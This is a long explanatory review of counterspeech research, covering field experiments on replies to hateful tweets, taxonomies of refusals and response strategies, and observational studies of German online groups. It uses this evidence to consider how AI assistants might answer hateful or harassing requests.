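# How AI assistants should answer hateful or harassing requests: the evidence from counterspeech research

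## What people ask for, what an assistant can answer, and who may be harmed

Some people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for text that attacks others. A *hateful request* asks for content that demeans or attacks people for belonging to a group, or asks the assistant to agree with such a view. A *harassing request* asks for help to insult, humiliate, threaten or bully a particular person. The assistant can comply, or it can decline with or without a reason, and a refusal can include sympathy, facts or an offer of something else. The choice may affect what the user does next. Few researchers have measured this directly, so most of the evidence comes from related studies of bullying, replies to hate on social media, messages that try to draw people away from extremism, and conversations with chatbots.

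Published figures give only a rough idea of how common hateful or harassing requests are. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, and 13.65% were hateful or harassing. That is a share of safety-related prompts, not of all prompts. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over publicly shared conversations. It flagged 2.9% of user turns, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, an older collection whose users got free access in return for their logs. The classifier also flags sexual and violent material, and according to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), such tools do not show whether the user is abusing the assistant itself. Both collections may also understate the problem, since people choose which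 chats to share and may hold back when they know researchers are reading.

### Four requests

Four examples cover most of the ground.

- Request A: a user wants a post that mocks an ethnic group.
- Request B: a teenager wants a message that will humiliate a classmate.
- Request C: a user wants the assistant to confirm that Jews control the banks.
- Request D: a content moderator wants hateful lines to test a filter, or a novelist wants them for a character.

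In request A, the *target* (the person or group the content is about) is harmed only if the user publishes the post. Publishing it also exposes *bystanders*, people who witness abuse but are neither its author nor its target. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) notes that abuse can damage the mental health of both targets and bystanders. But in survey results from UCLA (2026), 30% of students reported "no emotion" the last time they saw hate speech on social media, while 18% felt upset and 13% angry. Older students and heavier users of social media were more likely to feel nothing, possibly because they had become used to hate speech.

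Request B has a single target, who will very probably read the message. It is easy to imagine a teenager making this request. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots, and ASIS International's *Fast Facts* cite 2025 research in which more than 30% of US teenagers had been cyberbullied in the past 30 days and 16% had bullied others online. WestEd (2024) reports an association between cyberbullying and self-harm.

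Request C can do damage even if nobody publishes the answer. The claim is an old antisemitic conspiracy theory, and it is false. An assistant that agrees with it strengthens the user's belief, and the harm to Jews comes later, through what the user says and does.

Refusing request D may cause harm. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, describe how staff of non-governmental organisations wrote hateful examples, with replies, for CONAN, a dataset that researchers use to build systems for answering hate. An assistant that refused to help such people would hinder work against hate. But D can match A word for word. Yuan and colleagues sort prompts into benign, malicious and "dual-use", where the purpose is unclear, and they judge purpose from the prompt alone. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective and that their classifier sometimes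 marks an arguably dual-use prompt as malicious.

### The possible answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, based their classification of assistants' refusals on linguists' work on how people say no to each other. They first record whether the response delivers all, part or none of the requested text, even if the model announces a refusal, because it may then write the text anyway. Next they record the reason given, if any, which may be inability, the company's rules or ethics. Citing a rule attributes the limit to the company, whereas citing ethics implies that the request itself was wrong. Ethical reasons were the most common in the 16 models they audited. Finally, they record whether the refusal comes with additions such as an apology, concern for the user or an alternative, and they distinguish offering an alternative from carrying it out.

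For request B, the main options look like this:

| Answer | What the assistant does | In request B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Supplies the text | Writes the humiliating message |
| Bare refusal | Withholds the text and gives no reason | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | Withholds the text and explains why | "I won't write this, because its whole point is to hurt him." |
| Empathy appeal | Draws attention to how the target feels | "He would read this knowing that the whole class had seen it." |
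| Empathy towards the user | Attends to the user's own feelings | "It sounds as though he embarrassed you and you're still angry." |
| Correction | Gives facts and arguments against a false claim behind the request | "Sitting next to her on the bus doesn't show that he told her your secret." |
| Redirection | Declines the harmful part and offers another task, source or form of help | "I can help you tell him what he did, or write to a teacher." |

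*Perspective-taking* goes further than an empathy appeal by having the user imagine the situation from the target's side, for instance by picturing the same message written about themselves. Correction fits request B only when the anger comes from a mistaken belief, so it is better suited to request C.

Partial compliance is an awkward option for hateful or harassing requests. Yuan and colleagues train models to give general, non-operational guidance when a full answer would be unsafe. That makes sense for chemistry or computer security, but there is no obvious equivalent for an insult, because a milder version would still be an insult.

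Real answers often combine several of these moves, which makes it hard to study their separate effects. If an answer with a reason, some sympathy and an offer of help works better than a bare refusal, researchers can't tell from that comparison which part made it more effective.

### Counterspeech and its three audiences

*Counterspeech* is a direct reply that challenges hateful speech or tries to change what its author or audience does next. The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech* includes a similar definition from the Dangerous Speech Project, a research organisation. The toolkit distinguishes counterspeech from a "counternarrative", a broader alternative story that need not answer any particular post.

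Chung and colleagues describe the usual sequence, in which someone publishes hate, targets or bystanders see it, and then somebody replies. The reply may address the author, the target or the bystanders, and success means something different for each. A reply to the author aims to stop further hate or change a belief. A target may need protection and solidarity. A reply to bystanders aims to keep them from joining in, and perhaps to encourage them to object themselves.

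Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, reports that most of the counterspeakers she and her colleagues interviewed write mainly for the hundreds or thousands of people looking on, rather than to change whoever posted the hate, which they find very difficult. She therefore calls counterspeech effective if it dissuades those onlookers from spreading hate or prompts more of them to speak up, even if the person who posted the hate doesn't change.

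In *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025) sorted the replies people use into 25 strategies in five groups. They drew on interviews and focus groups with practitioners, on earlier lists and on their own work in conflict resolution.

| Group | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Defuse and distract | Humour; mockery; exposing bots or profit motives; encouraging the author to seek help; calming content |
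| Engage the speaker's perspective | Restating a grievance less harmfully; paraphrasing; care and empathy for the speaker; questions; support for part of the post |
| Identify shared values | Modelling constructive talk; setting limits that protect dignity; naming common ground; arguing from the speaker's own moral values; religious values |
| Stand up for victims | Empathy or solidarity with victims; inviting others to speak up; denouncing the post; warning of consequences; backing another person's reply |
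| Information and facts | News from other perspectives; scientific or legal evidence; undermining the speaker's reasoning; pointing out inconsistencies; showing that a supposed group trait occurs everywhere |

Two of these groups include responses called "empathy", but the word means nearly opposite things in them. In one group, the response tells the author that somebody cares about them, and in the other, that they have hurt somebody. Schirch and colleagues complain that some papers on empathy leave unclear which kind they tested. The distinction matters for request B because a designer who reads that "empathy works" could build a model that comforts the angry teenager or one that describes the classmate's pain, and evidence for one approach does not support the other.

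The meaning of "effective" also varies. Some organisations count how many people saw a reply, which is weak evidence that anyone changed. Researchers may instead measure whether the author deleted the post or posted less hate afterwards, whether the rest of the thread became calmer, or whether volunteers found the reply persuasive. These measures can give conflicting results. Schirch and colleagues cite two studies of Reconquista Internet, a German group whose members answered organised hate on Twitter. One found that the replies often mirrored the hostility they were meant to challenge. The other followed many conversations over several years and concluded that the group's efforts helped to reduce hate, which could be true even if the replies were often hostile.

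Schirch and colleagues call replies based on facts or empathy promising, but they find little evidence for any of the 25 strategies, and that finding deserves more weight. In *Beyond automation*, Cosola, Paciello and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in which people and AI systems produced counterspeech together. They found no shared classification for comparing results, and only a few studies that tested replies in real interaction or over a long period.

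### What changes when the request is private

Most counterspeech responds to a post that someone has already shared publicly. A request to an assistant is private and asks for help before publication, so much of the evidence on counterspeech applies only partly to assistants.

A private chat has no bystanders, who are the people most counterspeakers are trying to reach. Users may also show less restraint in private. For *MinorBench*, Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025) studied chat logs from schools, in which some pupils had tried racist slurs on the chatbot, and interviewed two teachers. One teacher had noticed far more inappropriate queries when pupils worked alone than when they worked in groups, where classmates would alert the teacher. This is one teacher's impression, but it is plausible. On the other hand, a user may find it easier to back down in private, with no followers to impress. Chung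 and colleagues mention that counterspeech sometimes succeeded in one-to-one discussions, in a few cases with lasting changes of belief, though this does not establish that the setting was the cause.

An assistant responds before the target has read anything, so a good answer can prevent harm that a later reply could only reduce. This early timing also makes success harder to observe. A researcher can check whether a hateful tweet has disappeared, but can't easily tell whether a teenager decided against sending a message. Another problem is *displacement*, when a person who meets a refusal or a ban gets the same content, or does the same thing, somewhere else. The teenager in request B may ask another assistant or write the message without help, which takes no special skill.

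An assistant's refusal also differs from a stranger's objection to a social media post because it denies the user help as well as sending a message. Even studies that look close to the assistant's situation tend not to involve such a refusal. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) studied 553 one-to-one conversations between chatbots and people who had posted toxic comments. Many participants thanked the bot for its advice, and some found it condescending. But the comments were already public, and the bot was not refusing a request to write more.

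Restrictions matter because they can provoke *reactance*, the urge to resist or do the opposite when one feels pushed or lectured. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* explains that when people believe they are free to do or think something and sense a threat to that freedom, they become motivated to restore it. *When Visual Communication Backfires* counts an attempt at persuasion as itself a threat. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* reports that people whose freedom is restricted by someone else may argue back, disparage the source or become aggressive, and that a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis) of 20 studies supported a view of reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts.

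An assistant can set this off by refusing, which limits what the user can get, and by moralising, which puts pressure on what the user may think. A bare refusal avoids moralising, but a good reason might make the refusal easier to accept, so we need experiments, not just the theory, to tell which answer is better.

### How to read the experiments

In a *randomised experiment*, researchers assign people to treatments by chance. Schirch and colleagues describe one with 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist content. Some received a reply that appealed to empathy with the victims, some a warning of consequences, some a humorous reply, and some no reply. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from either the replies or chance. Researchers usually call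 a difference "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

The users who received nothing formed the *control group*. Their behavior shows what would have happened anyway, since people sometimes delete posts or calm down without prompting. An assistant cannot be silent in quite the same way, and comparing a refusal with compliance would require researchers to hand out abusive text. The obvious substitute is a bare refusal, but the experiment can then show only whether another answer does better or worse than a bare refusal, not whether refusing helps.

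*Preregistration* means that before researchers see the results, they file a dated plan stating what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Without one, a team could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that came out well. A plan does not fix a poor measure, but it lets readers check whether the researchers later changed what they measured or how they analysed it.

Studies report effects in different units. If 10% of users in the control group delete a post and 13% do so after a reply, the effect is three *percentage points*, or a 30% relative increase. For scores on a scale, researchers often use the *standard deviation* (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Suppose that scores for warmth towards immigrants run from 0 to 100 with an SD of 20. An effect of 0.2 SD is then four points. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average person from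 the middle of the control group to above about 58% of it. Effects on different scales can all be expressed in SDs, but the scales still measure different things, so a shift of 0.2 SD in people's questionnaire answers may come with no change in what they post.

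## Field experiments: replies sent to people who had posted hate

Most field experiments on whether counterspeech changes the people who receive it have used Twitter (renamed X in 2023), because researchers can see what a user posts before and after a reply. The method has changed little since 2015. A team searches for tweets that contain slurs or hostile remarks about a group, checks them by hand, and randomly assigns each author to one of several messages or to a control group. An account run by the researchers then replies in public, usually within 24 hours, and the team tracks the author's posts for a few weeks. The users don't know they are in an experiment, so the results reflect what people did, not what they said they would do.

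### Who sends the reply

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, ran one of the first of these experiments, on 242 users who had aimed an anti-Black slur at another person. All were regularly offensive and, as far as Munger could tell, white men. Everyone outside the control group got the same message, which reminded them that "there are real people who are hurt when you harass them". Only the account that sent it differed. Its name and cartoon picture suggested either a white man or a Black man, and it had either at most ten followers or just over 500, which Munger had bought.

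The message had a significant effect only when it came from a white man with many followers. In the first week, users in that group cut their use of the slur by 0.26 a day more than the control group did. The difference was 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 over a month, and after two months Munger could no longer detect it. The other three groups also used the slur somewhat less, but not significantly. It remains uncertain how much the sender mattered, because each group had only about 50 users, and a significant result in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the two groups differ.

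Some users reacted badly. Among the 84 users who showed their real name or face, no version of the message reduced slurs, and those messaged by the Black account with few followers used the slur more often than the control group. The improvement appeared only among anonymous users, whom Munger had expected to be more resistant. Around 30% of the users who got a message answered it, some with abuse. Munger suspects that reactance made the effect harder to detect in the first week, because some users retaliated before they calmed down.

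In *#No2Sectarianism*, Siegel and Badaan (2020) studied 957 users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims, about two-thirds of whom lived in Gulf countries. Four of the five messages they tested appealed to either a shared Arab identity or a shared religion, with or without an endorsement from prominent figures, and the fifth mentioned no shared identity. Only the endorsed appeal to religion had a clear effect. Compared with the control group, its recipients posted 0.9 fewer anti-Shia tweets on the first day, 1.6 fewer over the rest of the first week, 2.8 fewer in the second week and 6.4 fewer over the remainder of the month. Neither the same appeal without the endorsement nor the endorsed appeal to Arab identity made a detectable difference.

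The true effect is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The successful group's average fell by 0.93 tweets on the first day, so it must have been at least 0.93 on the day used for comparison, when the average for the whole sample was 0.78. The group had apparently started from a higher level than the others, and part of its fall may have been a return to normal. Siegel and Badaan also found no significant effect in the first two weeks among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, although there were only 183 of them, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

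An AI assistant has no race and no followers, so Munger's result gives little reason to expect its disapproval alone to have much effect. Siegel and Badaan's result is more useful to a designer, since an assistant could quote a religious leader whom the user respects. But they tested such quotations in public, where the user also learns from them what other people will think of the post.

### What the reply says

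The wording of a reply may matter even when the sender stays the same. In Munger (2021), *Don’t @ Me*, which studied partisans arguing online before the 2016 US election, replies with a moral appeal reduced rudeness more than replies without one. Rudeness to political opponents is milder than ethnic hate, but two later experiments deal with hate directly.

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment with 1,350 Twitter users mentioned earlier. Between November 2020 and January 2021, the researchers sent replies from accounts that gave no hint of gender, ethnicity or nationality. An empathy appeal might read "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". A warning of consequences reminded users that friends and family could see the tweet too, and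 a humorous reply showed a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting".

Empathy appeals made recipients 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet (0.21 SD). Over the next four weeks, recipients also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than the control group (0.10 SD). *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, the Immigration Policy Lab, puts the drop in xenophobic tweets at about one-third. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect on anything the researchers measured.

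The deletion result is firmer than the fall in xenophobic tweets. Its *p-value*, the probability that researchers compare with the 5% threshold for significance, was 0.009, or 0.053 after correction for the six outcomes examined. For the fall in xenophobic tweets, the p-value was 0.056 before correction and 0.112 after. The researchers also had not preregistered the number of xenophobic tweets. They had preregistered the *share* of a user's tweets that were xenophobic, which did not change significantly.

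The users who received empathy appeals sent about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, so their number of hateful tweets could fall even if the hateful share of their tweets stayed the same. Fewer hateful tweets are better for the targets whatever the reason, but the result doesn't show that the recipients came to view immigrants more favorably. They may have found Twitter less pleasant after a stranger criticized them, or moved some of their posting elsewhere.

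Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, followed up on the promising result for empathy. Several members of the first team took part. From November 2021 to January 2022 they replied to xenophobic tweets by users who mostly lived in the United States, and they analysed 2,102 of these users. Three of their four messages tried in different ways to make the user see the tweet from the target's side:

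- *Traditional perspective-taking* asked the user to consider how hurtful the tweet would be if they belonged to the group.
- *Analogical perspective-taking* asked them to "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter" and told them that the target must feel the same.
- *Perspective-getting* passed on an experience: a friend or colleague from the group had received tweets like this, and they hurt every time.

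The fourth message expressed disapproval. It acknowledged that the user was angry but said they shouldn't use such language and that Twitter was nicer when people were respectful. Of the four messages, this one is most like a refusal that cites a rule.

In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet, compared with 6.6% of those sent a disapproving message and 8.7% of those sent one of the three perspective messages. The increase for the perspective messages is significant even after correction for the number of outcomes (p = 0.012), which makes it the most solid result on deletion in this literature. The table gives the effect of each message relative to no reply, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a p-value of 0.05 or less before correction.

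| Message | Deletion of the tweet | Xenophobic share of later tweets | Likes for the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional perspective-taking | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.11 |
| Analogical perspective-taking | +0.17* | −0.11 | −0.15* |
| Perspective-getting | +0.12* | −0.08 | −0.13* |
| Disapproval | +0.06 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Analogical perspective-taking looks best, but the differences between the three perspective messages are too small to rank them, and none was significantly better than disapproval. On later tweets, disapproval did about as well as the best of the others, and no message had a significant effect. So the evidence supports sending a perspective message over sending nothing, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that perspective-taking works better than a plain objection.

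The effect in the first experiment may also have been on the large side. Gennaro and colleagues class the 2020 empathy appeal as perspective-getting, and their own version of that message raised deletion by 0.12 SD, compared with 0.21 SD in the first experiment.

The replies seem to have influenced bystanders too. Tweets in the control group got 1.98 likes on average, compared with 1.50 after disapproval and 0.91 after a perspective message. The researchers counted a deleted tweet as having no likes, but this can't explain much of the drop unless the deleted tweets were unusually popular, because only 3.6% more of the tweets were deleted. Retweets also fell, from 0.28 to 0.14 after perspective messages and 0.10 after disapproval, though not significantly. Perhaps some people backed down because their tweets were getting less approval.

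The researchers received 418 answers, of which 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hateful message or attacked the account that had replied to them, and the rest were neutral. None of the researchers' messages provoked clearly more hostility than the others. A designer who judged the messages by these answers would have thought they failed, even though they increased deletions.

### Replies written by language models

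Hangartner, Gennaro and their colleagues used stock phrases. A language model can write a reply to a particular post, which might work better, since a user may not see why a remark is offensive until someone explains it. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested this on 2,664 X users in June and July 2024. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences, and was either one of five stock texts or a text that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had written for that post. With a control group that got no reply, this made five groups of about 530 people. Human-run accounts posted all the replies, and the users were not told that a model had written some of them.

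Stock warnings worked best. Over the next two weeks, users who received one posted an average of 1.03 fewer hateful tweets than the control group, which averaged 9.07 (p = 0.022). Llama's warnings had no such effect, and users who received them posted 0.84 more hateful tweets than those who received stock warnings (p = 0.032). Neither kind of warning significantly changed how many people deleted the original post.

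Empathy appeals seem to have made people less likely to delete their posts. In the control group 7.1% did so, compared with 3.9% after a stock empathy appeal and 3.7% after one written by Llama. After adjustment for differences between users, the reduction was 2.6 percentage points for the stock appeals (p = 0.055) and 2.9 points for Llama's (p = 0.035). The toxicity of users' posts, as scored by software, also rose more after Llama's empathy appeals than after the stock ones, though neither group differed significantly from the control group.

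This is weaker evidence of backfiring than some accounts suggest. Compared with no reply, Llama's warnings left the number of hateful posts almost unchanged, and its empathy appeals were followed by slightly fewer. An overview by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, links the model-written replies to an increase in hateful posts, but that increase appears only when Llama's warnings are compared with stock warnings. Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons and found four significant results, when chance alone would be expected to produce about one. None of the four p-values would stay below 0.05 under the correction that Hangartner and colleagues used. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that tailoring by a model helps, and some reason to worry that it harms.

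Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, got a more encouraging result in Poland, but they measured a different outcome. In August and September 2023, their account, which identified itself as a bot, posted 753 GPT-4 replies to tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees. The model drew on 23 articles from trusted sources and often included a link. Another 729 hateful tweets got no reply. The researchers then compared the two groups of tweets by likes per view.

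Among original tweets with at least ten further views, likes per view were 23% lower when the bot had replied (p = 0.027). The difference was small and not significant for original tweets with at least 100 further views, and there was no significant difference for tweets that were themselves replies. Among original tweets with at least ten views, comments per view were 158% higher when the bot had replied, not counting the bot's own. Podolak and colleagues suggest that many of these comments came from the tweet's author or from people who already followed the topic. Their finding is limited to the audience's reaction, because they did not examine whether the people who posted the tweets deleted anything or posted less hate later.

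Human reviewers rejected 406 of the 1,282 replies that GPT-4 drafted, mostly because the original tweet turned out not to be hateful. They rejected the others because the reply was poor, off topic or partly invented. Control tweets had no drafts to reject, so this filtering may have made the two groups slightly different. Because of it, the results apply to GPT-4 replies screened by people.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 date from 2023 and 2024, and current models write far better. Readers' ratings of model-written counterspeech can't show whether better writing would change the outcome, because a reply that volunteers admire may still have no effect on its recipient. Bär and colleagues tried GPT-4 before choosing Llama 3 and saw no real difference in the replies. It would take field tests with newer models to show whether the problem was the quality of the text or the use of tailored replies from strangers.

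### Why the results on warnings and empathy clash

Empathy appeals worked in the 2020 experiment, but warnings didn't. The results were nearly reversed in the 2024 experiment, although Bär and colleagues had modelled their stock messages on those used in 2020. Effects in this table are relative to sending no reply unless otherwise noted.

| Experiment | Message | Deletion of the post | Later hateful posts |
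|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues, 2020–21 | Empathy appeal | 8.4 points more | 1.3 fewer in four weeks (p = 0.056) |
| Hangartner and colleagues, 2020–21 | Warning | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Gennaro and colleagues, 2021–22 | Three perspective messages | 3.6 points more | No clear effect |
| Bär and colleagues, 2024 | Stock empathy appeal | 2.6 points fewer (p = 0.055) | No clear effect |
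| Bär and colleagues, 2024 | Stock warning | No clear effect | 1.0 fewer in two weeks |
| Bär and colleagues, 2024 | Llama's empathy appeal | 2.9 points fewer | No clear effect |
| Bär and colleagues, 2024 | Llama's warning | No clear effect | No clear effect; 0.8 more than after a stock warning |

The most obvious difference is the wording. The 2020 empathy appeal was one sentence about one group and how its members feel. The stock appeals of 2024 were several sentences long and never named the group. One included the line "Our words have the power to heal or to hurt", and another was an invitation to help build a kinder world. Someone who has just posted a slur may well feel preached at, which could cause reactance. The 2020 warnings mentioned only friends and family, whereas those of 2024 mentioned employers, legal trouble and the permanence of posts, which gives a person more to lose.

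Llama's replies are harder still to classify. Its instructions were to explain why each post was harmful, as well as to show empathy or give a warning. One of its "empathy" replies, to a post about Muslims, began by saying that the user might feel frustrated, then objected to generalising about a community, and ended with a call to build bridges. This combines empathy towards the user with an argument and a moral, and hardly mentions how the targets feel. If it failed, we can infer little from that about the short appeal of 2020.

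Bär and colleagues point to changes on X, which they say had become more hostile by 2024 and where users may have faced fewer repercussions for what they posted. This could explain why appeals to decency lost their effect. It explains the results for warnings less well, because warnings of consequences should be less convincing where users face fewer of them, unless users were thinking mainly of consequences from their employers.

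The teams also counted posts differently. In the 2020 experiment, users who received empathy appeals posted less hate largely because they posted less of everything. Bär and colleagues looked at no more than 100 posts per user after the reply, so if a heavy user went from 400 posts to 300, their count of hateful posts might not change. Because of this cap alone, the team could have missed an effect like the one in 2020. But the cap doesn't explain why the two experiments had conflicting results on deletion.

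Small samples can explain some of the remaining disagreement. The 2020 experiment had only 269 people in the warning group, so it would often miss an effect below about 0.15 SD and could easily have missed a modest benefit from warnings. Bär and colleagues consider a shortage of data unlikely in their study because their total sample was larger, but they split it five ways, which left each group only about twice the size of the earlier treatment groups. A small experiment is less likely to show apparent harm from both kinds of empathy appeal than to miss a benefit, so chance is not a convincing explanation for the whole disagreement.

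Users may also have recognised the tailored replies as machine-written and felt deceived, as Bär and colleagues suggest. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, a report from the German research institute bidt, lists replies that seem impersonal, manipulative or inauthentic among the risks. In Munger's experiment, only three of the 242 users accused the accounts of being bots, but that was in 2015, when fewer people were looking out for them. Nobody asked the users in the 2024 experiment what they had suspected. But the stock empathy appeals, which people had written, did almost as badly on deletion as Llama's, so machine authorship can't be the main reason that empathy failed there.

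CREST reports that people trust counterspeech less when they learn that AI wrote it. An assistant's users already know they are talking to a machine, so they have no reason to feel tricked, but its sympathy might still seem insincere. CREST also describes an experiment on Reddit in which a bot posing as a man replied to aggressive comments. Aggression fell among the users it answered but not among users of other forums. Posing as a person may have made the bot more effective, and an assistant can't do that.

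On balance, the evidence favours a short, concrete appeal about the people the post hurts over a warning. Two preregistered experiments found that such appeals led more people to delete the post, and the second result survives correction for multiple outcomes. Stock warnings have one favourable result, on a single outcome, and one null result. But largely the same team ran both favourable empathy experiments, before X changed hands, and the only test since then points the other way.

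### People who have not yet posted

Everyone who received a reply in these experiments had already published something hateful. A user who asks an assistant for a post that mocks an ethnic group, as in request A, has not yet published that post. Some of these users have often posted hate and want better material, while others are trying out an idea they might drop. The experiments provide no evidence about the second group.

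A later trial suggests that the milder cases may be easier to influence. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 Nigerian users of X who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice. For 20 weeks from November 2023, they used advertisements rather than replies, aiming a 42-second video at the treatment group in which Nigerian celebrities promoted better relations. Hate posts fell by 2.5% across that group. Fewer than half of its members received an advertisement, and among those who did, hate posts fell by an estimated 5.5%. About three-quarters of the effect lasted for the following four months.

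The fall was 3.2% among users whose posts had contained relatively little hate, while the more hateful half showed no significant change. The difference between the halves may be partly chance, and even the milder users had engaged with hate before. Total posting also fell, by 4.6%, so, as in the 2020 experiment, people may have been posting less without changing what they said. Still, the effect was small but real, and the video reached people before they wrote their next hateful post, as an assistant's answer would. Prompts shown just before someone posts are closer to the assistant's position.

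Deletion, the best-supported outcome, has no equivalent before publication. Someone who has posted a hateful tweet can delete it with one click to avoid further criticism, but a user who hasn't written one yet has no criticism to avoid. Warnings also apply less well before publication. "Your family can see this" is a fact about a public tweet, but in a private chat it is a prediction about a post the user may never make, or may make under another name.

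The experiments also can't show what refusing request A would add by withholding the text, because the control groups received no reply, and users who did receive one could ignore it and carry on as before. The researchers followed only one account per person, so a user who moved to a second account or another platform would have looked like a success.

The gap is wider for request B. Munger's users had at least attacked a particular person, but they were adults, and Munger excluded pairs who seemed to be friends. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate knows the target, expects to see him the next day and probably has a grievance. Telling the teenager how the classmate would feel might have more effect than a similar reply between strangers on X, or it might suggest that the message would work.

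## Observational studies of online communities: counterspeech, bans and migration

The Twitter experiments followed individual accounts, mostly for a few weeks. Researchers usually have to rely on *observational* studies, which examine events that nobody randomised, to learn how whole conversations change over several years or what users do after a site closes their forum. These studies can cover far more people, but they make it harder to tell what caused what.

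The main danger is *confounding*, where something else affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. After a terrorist attack, for example, hateful posts increase, and so do replies that object to them. A researcher who compares days will find the most counterspeech on the most hateful ones, and may wrongly conclude that counterspeech provokes hate. One who looks only at the weeks after the attack will see hate fall as the news fades, and may wrongly credit counterspeech.

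Researchers try to reduce confounding by *matching*. For each user who received a certain kind of reply, they look for another who posted something similar in a similar discussion but got a different kind of reply, or none. Matching only accounts for differences the researchers measured. If counterspeakers can sense which users are wavering and mostly answer those, the matched users will still differ.

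### Two organised groups in Germany

The best-known observational study concerns Reconquista Internet, the German group mentioned earlier, and its far-right opponent, Reconquista Germanica. The far-right group organised before the 2017 federal election and gave its members daily orders for coordinated online attacks. Reconquista Internet formed in late April 2018, soon after journalists exposed Reconquista Germanica, and asked its members to answer hate with "love and reason". About 62,000 people registered on its server, but within a few months only 4,000 to 5,000 were active.

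Garland, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online*, analysed Twitter conversations from 2015 to 2018 that began with posts by 23 German news outlets, journalists and politicians. They reported 181,370 conversations, which members of the team later corrected to 130,394. Before May 2018, about 30% of the tweets were hateful and 13% were counterspeech. By that autumn, hate fell to around 25% and counterspeech rose to 21–22%.

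Because these are shares, part of the fall in hate follows automatically from the rise in counterspeech. If people had added 11 counterspeech tweets to every 100 existing tweets and the amount of hate had stayed the same, counterspeech would have risen to about 22% of the total and hate would have dropped to 27%. That drop is more than half of the fall that Garland and colleagues observed.

The rest of the fall could have several causes. Garland and colleagues make no causal claim, since they could find no comparable set of conversations that the group had left alone. The journalists' exposure of Reconquista Germanica may have discouraged its members, and large political rallies took place in the same months. The researchers also chose which accounts to study partly on advice from Reconquista Internet, whose members knew where the two groups were most active. If the far-right users stopped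 posting under those accounts and moved to others, the data would show less hate even though the total had not fallen.

The improvement may not have lasted, either. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers measured hate in the same conversations with new software. They found that hate dipped briefly after Reconquista Internet formed, then rose, but was still below its earlier level when the data ended in December 2018.

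A finding by Garland and colleagues suggests why organised counterspeech might work better than isolated replies. While only the far right was organised, more counterspeech on one day predicted more hate the next. After Reconquista Internet formed, more counterspeech predicted less hate and further counterspeech the next day. The researchers' explanation is that people speak up when they expect others to back them. A private chat with an AI assistant would lack this benefit because nobody else can join in.

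### Hostile replies and mild ones

Keller and Askanius (2020), in *Combatting hate and trolling with love and reason?*, took a much less favourable view of counterspeech in the same conflict. They read both groups' internal documents and 709 Facebook comments on three news articles. Most of the counterspeech they found fell short of civic and moral standards, and in their judgement it spurred on the hostility. Both sides treated the argument as a battle between good and evil.

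Part of the disagreement may come from what each study counted. Garland's software was trained to recognize counterspeech using tweets by members of Reconquista Internet, so it could count a tweet as counterspeech however rude it was. One of the paper's examples tells supporters of the far-right party AfD that they are voting for Nazis. A rise in such tweets would look like success in Garland's study and failure in the other. Keller and Askanius read the comments more closely, but they covered only three articles on one platform, so their study can't show how counterspeech affected hate in general.

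Hostile counterspeech is common elsewhere too. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate* (2018), Mathew, Saha and colleagues labelled 6,898 YouTube comments that opposed hateful videos about Jews, Black people or LGBT people. About 40% of the comments used hostile language, and only 11% presented facts.

Lasser and colleagues used software to classify 1.15 million tweets from the German conversations to find out which styles are followed by less hate. They looked at the next tweet by the user who had received a reply, the rest of the discussion, and the following days on Twitter as a whole. They used matching only for the first of these, so the other two columns of this table show associations over time.

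| Style of tweet | Same user's next tweet | Rest of the discussion | Following days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion without insults | Less hate | Less hate in the long run | Less hate |
| Sarcasm | No reliable change | Less hate in the long run, sometimes after a brief rise | No reliable change |
| "Constructive" comment, such as facts, questions or pointing out contradictions | No reliable change in hate, but more toxicity | Less hate at first in some discussions; more extreme speech in the long run | Less toxicity, but more extreme speech |
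| Mention of an opposing group | More hate | More hate in the long run | More hate |
| Anger | More hate | More hate | More hate at first, but less in the long run |

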